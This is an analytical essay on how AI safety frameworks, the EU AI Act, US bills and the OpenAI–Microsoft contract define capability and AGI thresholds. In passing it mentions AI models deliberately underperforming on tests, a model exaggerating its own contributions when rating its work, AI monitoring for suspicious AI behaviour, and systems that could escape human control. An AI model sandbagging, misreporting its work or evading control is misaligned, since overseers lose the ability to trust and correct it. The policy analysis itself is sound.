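Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived created no obligations, but AI companies' safety rules attach duties to thresholds, so the companies have had to be more specific. They base the thresholds on particular abilities that could lead to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or speeding up AI research itself, rather than on an overall human level.

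Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. Anthropic describes its original approach as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a stated level of ability, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

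This approach suits jagged systems, because a threshold for one dangerous ability can catch a model that is weak in other ways.

### One threshold from each company

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which the policy defines as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate.

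OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for each type of risk. According to OpenAI, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. For AI self-improvement, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold as an impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant. The framework measures that impact relative to how the researchers worked in 2024.

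Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels". In version 3.0, a model reached one of these levels if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm "at severe scale".

| Choice | Anthropic: doubled pace | OpenAI: High self-improvement | Google DeepMind: weapons uplift |
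|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All the work of improving AI | AI research at OpenAI | Steps towards an attack, in scenarios the company selects |
| Reference group | AI developers without significant help from AI | OpenAI's researchers, each with a human assistant | People with low to medium resources who lack the model |
| Measure | Rate of progress in AI capabilities | Impact on research; no unit given | Added expected harm |
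| Cut-off | Two years of progress in one | As much impact as the assistants would have | "Severe"; no number given |
| Test conditions | Observed or expected; AI must plausibly cause a substantial part | Compared with 2024 | The company's own scenarios |
| What reaching it triggers | Closer monitoring, security research, alignment assessments | Security controls | Safeguards and an internally approved safety case |

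Only Anthropic's threshold has a numerical cut-off. The other two leave more to judgement, because whoever applies them must decide what counts as a model's "impact" or "severe" harm before measuring it.

The duties that these thresholds trigger also vary. At OpenAI, a High rating for self-improvement triggers only security controls, while a High rating in biology or cybersecurity also triggers safeguards against misuse before the company releases the model to outsiders. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, ailabwatch noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, and ConductAtlas reports that an internal body must approve this argument before the company can deploy a model widely.

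Once its models reach the research threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models have harmful goals. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop development. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* objects that version 3 of the policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or halt on its own if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic (2026) responded to a related concern in April by clarifying that it remains free to pause even if the policy does not require it.

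### Parity, uplift and pace

These thresholds involve three kinds of comparison. One is parity between a system and a worker, as in the example of the hospital and its translators. A model that could replace Anthropic's research staff would have parity with them.

To measure uplift, evaluators compare people who have the system with similar people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a laboratory procedure with a chatbot's help and 30 succeed, while only 10 of another 1,000 succeed without it. The chatbot has tripled the success rate, but it may still be much worse than a biologist. A model could also outscore biologists on a written exam and provide no uplift, if beginners fail because they lack steady hands or clean equipment. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold concerns uplift to the researchers who would use the model, even though its mention of an engineer suggests parity.

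A threshold based on pace compares the rate of progress in one period with the rate in another. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, and AI lets them do everything else twice as fast, a ten-week project will still involve five weeks of waiting but only two and a half weeks of work. The researchers are twice as productive when they work, but the project moves only 1.33 times as fast (10/7.5).

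A pace threshold also applies to a company's research as a whole. Three models, many engineers and a larger computing budget may all contribute to a doubling of the pace, so no single model may have crossed the threshold.

### Biology: known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe and then use it. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

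CB-1 is an uplift threshold, so the most direct test is an experiment with novices. In a randomised trial run in 2025 and published in February 2026, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that modelled the production of a virus, and only some of them could use AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. The trial is therefore compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%, but also with AI making no difference or lowering the rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

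The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks, but it cannot establish the same about the models of late 2026. Time horizons have grown several-fold since then. Although METR measures them on software and not laboratory work, this growth makes the 2025 models a poor guide to their successors. Repeating the trial with current models would help, but such experiments take months to run and publish, so companies will always have replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

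Companies therefore often act before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the equivalent of CB-1. It did not have to show that the model had reached it. Acting without proof is sensible when failing to guard a dangerous model would be much worse than guarding a harmless one.

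The trial is even less informative about CB-2, because the people who might develop a novel weapon are experts. The earlier version of CB-2 covered any model that could significantly help groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that since version 3.3, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

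The revision changed both the threshold's level and its basis of comparison, from how much a model helps a team to whether it matches the world's best specialists. A model could save an expert team months of work and still be unable to replace the team's leading scientist.

Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic published its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. These findings are consistent under the new wording, but Anthropic would have found it much harder to explain under the old wording why significant uplift did not meet the threshold. It could still have argued that the help did not extend to weapons worse than any past catastrophe.

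Anthropic has a reasonable case for the new wording. Any good research assistant gives an expert team significant help, so the old threshold might have applied to a model that merely summarised papers well. Anthropic says the change makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas, the company also calls it a clarification, not a substantive revision. That is hard to accept, because replacing "help a team" with "substitute for a leading specialist" could change whether the same model meets the threshold.

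### AI research: an intern and a quarter of the work

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in the post *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This estimate comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index.

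OpenAI defines its intern threshold by the length and type of task a system can do. Anthropic's index is the share of one company's work that Claude leads, so it can rise without any improvement in the model. Suppose Claude leads 10 of a company's 100 research tasks. Because those tasks now take little effort, the company adds 100 small experiments, and Claude leads 80 of them. Claude's share rises from 10% to 45%, although people still lead the same 90 tasks. An index that weighted tasks by importance would rise less, but someone would have to judge how important each task is.

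Both companies rated themselves, OpenAI with its own measurements and Anthropic with its own models. A model can rate far more work than a person could read, but one that exaggerates its contributions when describing its own work may also exaggerate another copy's. People could check a random sample of the ratings without knowing which tasks Claude had rated as its own.

The word "intern" also suggests more independence than OpenAI found. More than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene. Those tasks are evidence that AI and people can do the work together, but they don't show how much the system could finish on its own.

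Neither announcement meant that a company had reached a threshold in its safety rules. OpenAI's High threshold depends on the effect on all its researchers, while Anthropic's depends on the pace of progress. Claude could lead 26% of the work without doubling that pace if most of the work it led was routine.

### Deciding whether progress has doubled

Under Anthropic's policy, the doubling counts only if a substantial part of it plausibly comes from automation rather than extra staff or computing power, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.

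The choice between these baselines can matter a great deal. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index. After the company hires more researchers, but while AI still contributes little, they gain 13 points a year. With AI's help, they gain 20. That is double the original rate, but only 1.54 times the fastest rate without much help from AI. Doubling that rate would require a gain of 26 points a year.

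For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks working with the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and conducted around 15 interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them as finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

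Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more.) If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR's central estimate would therefore not meet a rule that required AI alone to double the pace. Anthropic's looser rule requires AI to cause only a substantial part of the doubling.

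The confidence interval extends well to either side of two, so the benchmark scores cannot show whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. More precise private figures could not settle the question either. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's unredacted figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read her colleagues' later assessment and thought Anthropic had crossed it.

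Anthropic then changed its position within two weeks while preparing to sell shares to the public. In its amended prospectus of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a further amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

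Both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is sensible, because a company that doubles its pace and needs six months of test results to confirm the change will make as much progress before it acts as it used to make in a year. Anthropic also admitted in the November filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

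But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a test score. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic also redacted METR's discussion of forecasts for future models, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster and so worsen the risks.

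Some of the planned responses were already under way. Anthropic had wanted an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* later reported that Anthropic had slowed the development of new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a six-week delay that would apply until January and continue beyond that if the company was dissatisfied with its progress.

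### Judgement, checking and changing the rules

A threshold tied to harm is most useful if someone can tell when a model has reached it, and this has become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was then one of its thresholds, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

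Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

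OpenAI also used judgement the first time it rated a model Critical. In August 2026, it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI formally rated the model Critical on 1 September but still began releasing it two days later, restricting its full cyber abilities to a small group.

In all three frameworks, the company that builds the model also decides whether it has reached the threshold. Declaring AGI, as Huang did, may gain a company publicity, but companies have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold, because doing so brings costs and delays. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers Google's latest version an improvement overall but criticises it for still depending on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

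Outside reviews help, but the company sets their limits. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic did not remove anything. Readers of the acceleration report, by contrast, have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, although METR disclosed where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

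The companies can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's tests for AI research have changed several times.

| Version in force | Test or threshold for AI research | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | Tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Human working time |
| From March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level AI research; separately, dramatic acceleration | Parity; pace |
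| From February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Pace |
| From April 2026 | The same, with "progress" meaning AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity | Pace |

Some of these changes were improvements. The ability to do tasks of two to eight hours was an early warning that could be checked, but models can now do many such tasks without causing a catastrophe. The April 2026 clarification removed an ambiguity. Still, Anthropic replaced its whole policy only two weeks after reporting that it was getting hard to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was considering another update in late 2026 to preserve human control over the development of new models.

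Competition can weaken a rule even when the threshold stays the same. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's rewritten framework allowed the company to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". A model is just as dangerous to the public when a competitor sells an equally dangerous one, though releasing a second one may add less harm.

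Companies need to revise thresholds when they learn more about a danger, so a ban on changes would be a mistake. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show what it changed, but not what difference the changes made. Whenever a company rewrites a threshold, it could apply both the old and new wording to its latest model and publish the results. For CB-2, that would have shown whether Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold because of its capabilities or because of the new wording.

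## Thresholds in laws and contracts

Scientists can leave a threshold uncertain until they have more data, but a legal threshold has to be clearly met or not met on a particular date, because once it is met somebody owes money, has to file a report or loses a licence. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is informative as research, but if a statute had imposed a duty at a twofold speed-up, the estimate would have been too uncertain for a judge to decide whether the duty had begun.

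Besides making the five choices, people who draft laws and contracts therefore have to name someone with the authority to decide, make sure that person can get the evidence, and provide a rule for doubtful cases. One such rule is a presumption, which treats something as true until the affected party shows otherwise.

### Two tiers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models and doesn't use the terms "AGI" or "human-level". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* says a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or whose performance counts as competent. That is a problem for developers who need to know whether they have duties under the Act, such as publishing a summary of their training content.

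The European Commission set a computing threshold in guidelines published in July 2025. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines had suggested 10²², so models between the two figures would have been presumed general-purpose under the draft but are not under the final version.

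The figure is only indicative. According to the law firm Freshfields, models that only transcribe speech or enlarge images are too narrow to qualify, however much computation went into them. A model below the figure can still qualify if it is general enough. Developers know how much computation they used, but outsiders may struggle to apply the figure. The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much computation and another 126 that might have.

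The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which usually means models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu). The definition therefore compares a model with other models rather than with humans.

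Read literally, this definition is norm-referenced, so a model's status can change when other models improve. A model that led the field in 2025 might no longer match the most advanced models in 2026, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A regulator worried about such attacks needs a threshold based on a fixed level of ability.

In practice, the Act mostly relies on a fixed compute threshold. According to the Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but has to make the case itself.

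As the best models improve, last year's models stop meeting the relative definition but stay above the absolute figure of 10²⁵. The Commission can raise or lower this figure, and under one of the Act's recitals it is expected to do so as algorithms and hardware improve.

The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that recommends the number of users as a key indicator. Because this indicator measures exposure rather than ability, it is reasonable for a law about harm but unsuitable for a test of intelligence. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice to 100 million people may do more harm than a much more capable system with 50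 users.

Researchers have tried to replace the number with a measurement of ability. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring models on ADeLe's demand scales in four areas: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It then combines the scores into a single measure of generality, which again raises the problem of how to combine an uneven profile. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) addresses the Act's higher tier. The Commission's research service published the study, which does not represent the Commission's position.

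### Computation as a stand-in for ability

Training computation has practical advantages as the basis for a legal threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a duty can begin before the model exists. Unlike a test score, the amount of computation does not depend on the harness, the choice of questions or how hard the human volunteers tried, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test.

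The usual rule of thumb for a language model is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text. These two numbers are enough to estimate, without testing the model, that its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

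Training computation is only a rough guide to ability. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but better algorithms and data let developers get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed for a given level of ability halved every year, for example, then after three years a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply to it. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and obtain much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the computation.

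Ability also depends on how much computation a system uses while it works. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort as at low effort. Both scores came from the same trained model, so a count of training computation would be identical for the two settings.

Slaughter and May explain that, under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot find out the original amount for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This rule is easy to apply, but a modification that takes very little computation, such as removing a model's refusal to discuss weapons, can matter much more than a large update to its knowledge of cooking.

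These weaknesses are serious if a law treats the amount of computation as proof of ability, but less so if passing the threshold only obliges a developer to test the model and report the results. An airport metal detector similarly picks out people to search without proving that anyone has a weapon. It misses ceramic knives, and a computation threshold can likewise miss small, able models, so the law needs another way to catch them.

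### American triggers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes fine-tuning as well as the original training. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Training LLaMa-3.1-405B took more operations than the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's.

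New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but added a condition that the computation cost more than $100 million. It covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have closed part of the gap that distillation opens. The bill originally identified large developers by how much they had spent on training, but later amendments replaced this with California's revenue test.

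Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. A small company with a highly capable model would avoid the heaviest duties until its sales grew. That may be a sensible way to protect new businesses, but it further weakens the link between the law's trigger and the danger a model poses.

SB 53 compares machines with people once, in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This criterion is functional because it concerns what the system does and does not require a prosecutor to show that a machine can form an intention. It sets no level of ability, since an incompetent system can also cause deaths.

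Some legislators have tried to define the most advanced AI directly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" by three abilities. Such a system would have to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and have the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control.

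| Choice | EU Act: general-purpose model | EU Act: high-impact capabilities | Senate bill: artificial superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A wide range of distinct tasks | Unstated | Most domains or tasks |
| Reference group | Unstated | The most advanced AI models | Humans, with no group specified |
| Measure | Unstated; the Commission uses computation as a guide | Technical tools and benchmarks; computation for the presumption | Cognitive performance, with no test specified |
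| Cut-off | "Significant" generality | Match or exceed | Match or exceed at "most" |
| Test conditions | Unstated | Unstated | The system as it is, or after easy modification |

The Senate bill's definition of superintelligence is surprisingly easy to meet. It requires a system to equal people at most cognitive tasks, which is closer to what other writers call AGI, and someone persuaded by Chen and colleagues might think current systems already do this. The requirement of autonomy is more demanding, but the condition about self-modification is easy to meet because it includes the word "potentially". A judge would have to decide which humans and which tasks count. The bill avoids some of this difficulty by basing its main testing duty on the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws.

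### What declaring AGI would have changed for Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft made large sums of money depend on AGI. Their 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost of a news item, reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

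The contract's wording is almost the same as that of OpenAI's Charter, but the Charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a system". A lawyer could argue that under the contract one system must do most of the work, so a thousand specialised programs would not count. The opposing lawyer could reply that contracts often treat the singular as including the plural. The contract also leaves "most" as open as the Charter does, though it could have been more definite. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a more definite test by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which weights jobs by how much money they involve and sets the cut-off at 50%. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI.

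OpenAI's published terms later gave the decision to its own board. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that once the board's six members decided OpenAI had attained AGI, the system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Those licences applied only to "pre-AGI technology". On this wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models and lost access to the new one. Some press accounts describe a broader loss, including Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, which reports that a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access altogether.

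Press reports then described a profit test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 article in The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Neither company has published this term.

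The words "only when" make the $100 billion profit a necessary condition for AGI, not a sufficient one. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the requirement that AGI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Willison asks whether AGI had become whatever could make $100 billion, but a payroll program that earned that much would fail the performance requirement.

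Profit is a poor measure of ability. Suppose two companies own equally able systems, but one earns $5 billion a year and the other earns $1 billion because a new competitor forced it to cut prices. At those rates, the first would reach $100 billion in 20 years and the second in 100. The test makes more sense as a contract term. Profits are much easier to check than intelligence, and the figure protected investors from losing their returns to an early declaration of AGI. Even so, the reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, so the companies could have argued about forecasts long before the money arrived. Fletcher and Khan also ask how anyone would decide which profits AGI itself had generated.

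### The panel, then the dates

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement on 28 October under which an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. The announcement did not include the contractual definition of AGI or explain who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or how long they would have.

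The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. This protected Microsoft against an early declaration, its main risk, because OpenAI would have gained from a positive verdict. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue and was to keep doing so until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI's revenue were $40 billion a year (an invented figure), each year of delay would cost it about $8 billion. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a threshold like this may reward postponement and ambiguity even if the technology stays the same. In this contract, postponement would have rewarded Microsoft, not OpenAI.

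The same agreement used a different kind of threshold, limits on computation, for Microsoft's own research. Microsoft's models would be subject to these limits if it built AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property before OpenAI declared AGI. The companies could enforce the limits without having to define intelligence.

On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed. Two months later, the companies revised the main financial terms. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap.

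| Term | Published in October 2025 | Published in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
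| Sale of OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from its phrase about technology progress that the clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Quartz (2026) reported more narrowly that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before determining its obligations. The narrower reading is safer because the announcement does not specify what happened to the October term on research methods. For the payments and the main licence, though, the companies replaced AGI with dates and a sum of money.

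### Who writes, certifies and revises

The history of this contract is hard to judge by its definition alone, because the wording mattered less than who applied it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, offers a way to examine both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

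- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test;
- whether it requires breadth across different areas;
- whether it states if the system must act autonomously;
- whether it specifies what the system is compared with;
- whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

Aguilera Briones does not add these ratings together, because a total would hide where definitions differ. He rates the Charter's definition "partial" for agreement on a test because the outcome is measurable in principle, but the measurement would be enormous and disputed. He gives his worst ratings to the loose claim that AI is AGI because it beats people at many tasks, since whoever makes the claim can pick the tasks and the people afterwards.

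A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or challenge it, and who may revise it. An interest in the result is a reason to want an outside check, though it does not make a definition wrong. The table applies the audit to the October 2025 contract and the EU's 10²⁵ rule.

| Question | OpenAI–Microsoft contract, October 2025 | EU presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP |
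|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The two companies | EU legislators |
| Who gains? | OpenAI from an early verdict, Microsoft from a late one | Developers, from staying below the figure |
| Who certifies? | OpenAI declares; the panel verifies | Developers notify; the Commission can designate models |
| Who can check or challenge it? | The panel, by a process the companies did not publish | The Commission can investigate; developers can argue for an exception and go to court |
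| Who may revise it? | The two companies, in private | The Commission, by a published act that Parliament or the Council can block |

The EU's rule does much better on this audit, although it measures ability far less directly. Keeping the ratings separate from the audit makes it easier to see that a public process can adopt a poor measure and that a company with a strong interest can write a precise one.

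Aguilera Briones proposed the framework, chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself. He accepts that independent raters need to test whether they would reach the same results, but none have done so. The audit's questions are therefore more useful than its scores.

### Certifying AGI, or leaving it out

Aguilera Briones argues that countries need "definitional sovereignty", the capacity to set, contest and certify the definitions their rules depend on. A country could adopt a foreign standard and keep this capacity if it could audit the standard, help revise it and abandon it. Giving the decision to a domestic ministry or favoured company would not be enough, because they could also have a stake in the outcome.

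His case is strongest where a legal text already uses the term. If a contract doesn't say who decides whether a system qualifies, the parties may have to ask a judge. Fletcher and Khan report that Musk claimed in court filings that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of AGI. Under a definition as open as the Charter's, a judge would have to decide which workers and jobs to consider and what "most" means after the dispute had started, when each side knew which choices would help it win. A public body with published tests and a right of appeal could make those choices in advance.

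Aguilera Briones chose his criteria for settling public verdicts about whether AGI has arrived, and he grants that they would carry different weight for other purposes. A rule meant to trigger early precautions can allow more false alarms. But many legal purposes don't require a verdict on AGI. The EU and California base duties on computation, revenue and risk, while OpenAI and Microsoft found that they could use dates to divide their money. A law about biological weapons can specify the help a model gives to novices, and one about dismissals can apply when an employer replaces workers, regardless of what replaces them. These triggers are easier to check and closer to the law's purpose.

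Certification would also be expensive and would quickly go out of date. A regulator would have to recruit suitable people for a human baseline, choose a harness and repeat the work whenever a company released an important model. A company could advertise a positive certificate, and a negative one could reassure people about a system that was weak in general but very good at finding security holes.

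Leaving AGI out is therefore the better default. The exception is a rule whose purpose depends on broad ability, such as a treaty that forbids building a system able to outperform people at nearly everything. Computation could help enforce such a treaty but not define what it forbids. The drafters would have to write the five choices into the text and give the decision to a body that neither sells the systems nor competes with their sellers. They would also need to specify in advance how that body may revise the test, with changes applying only to systems it has not yet judged.
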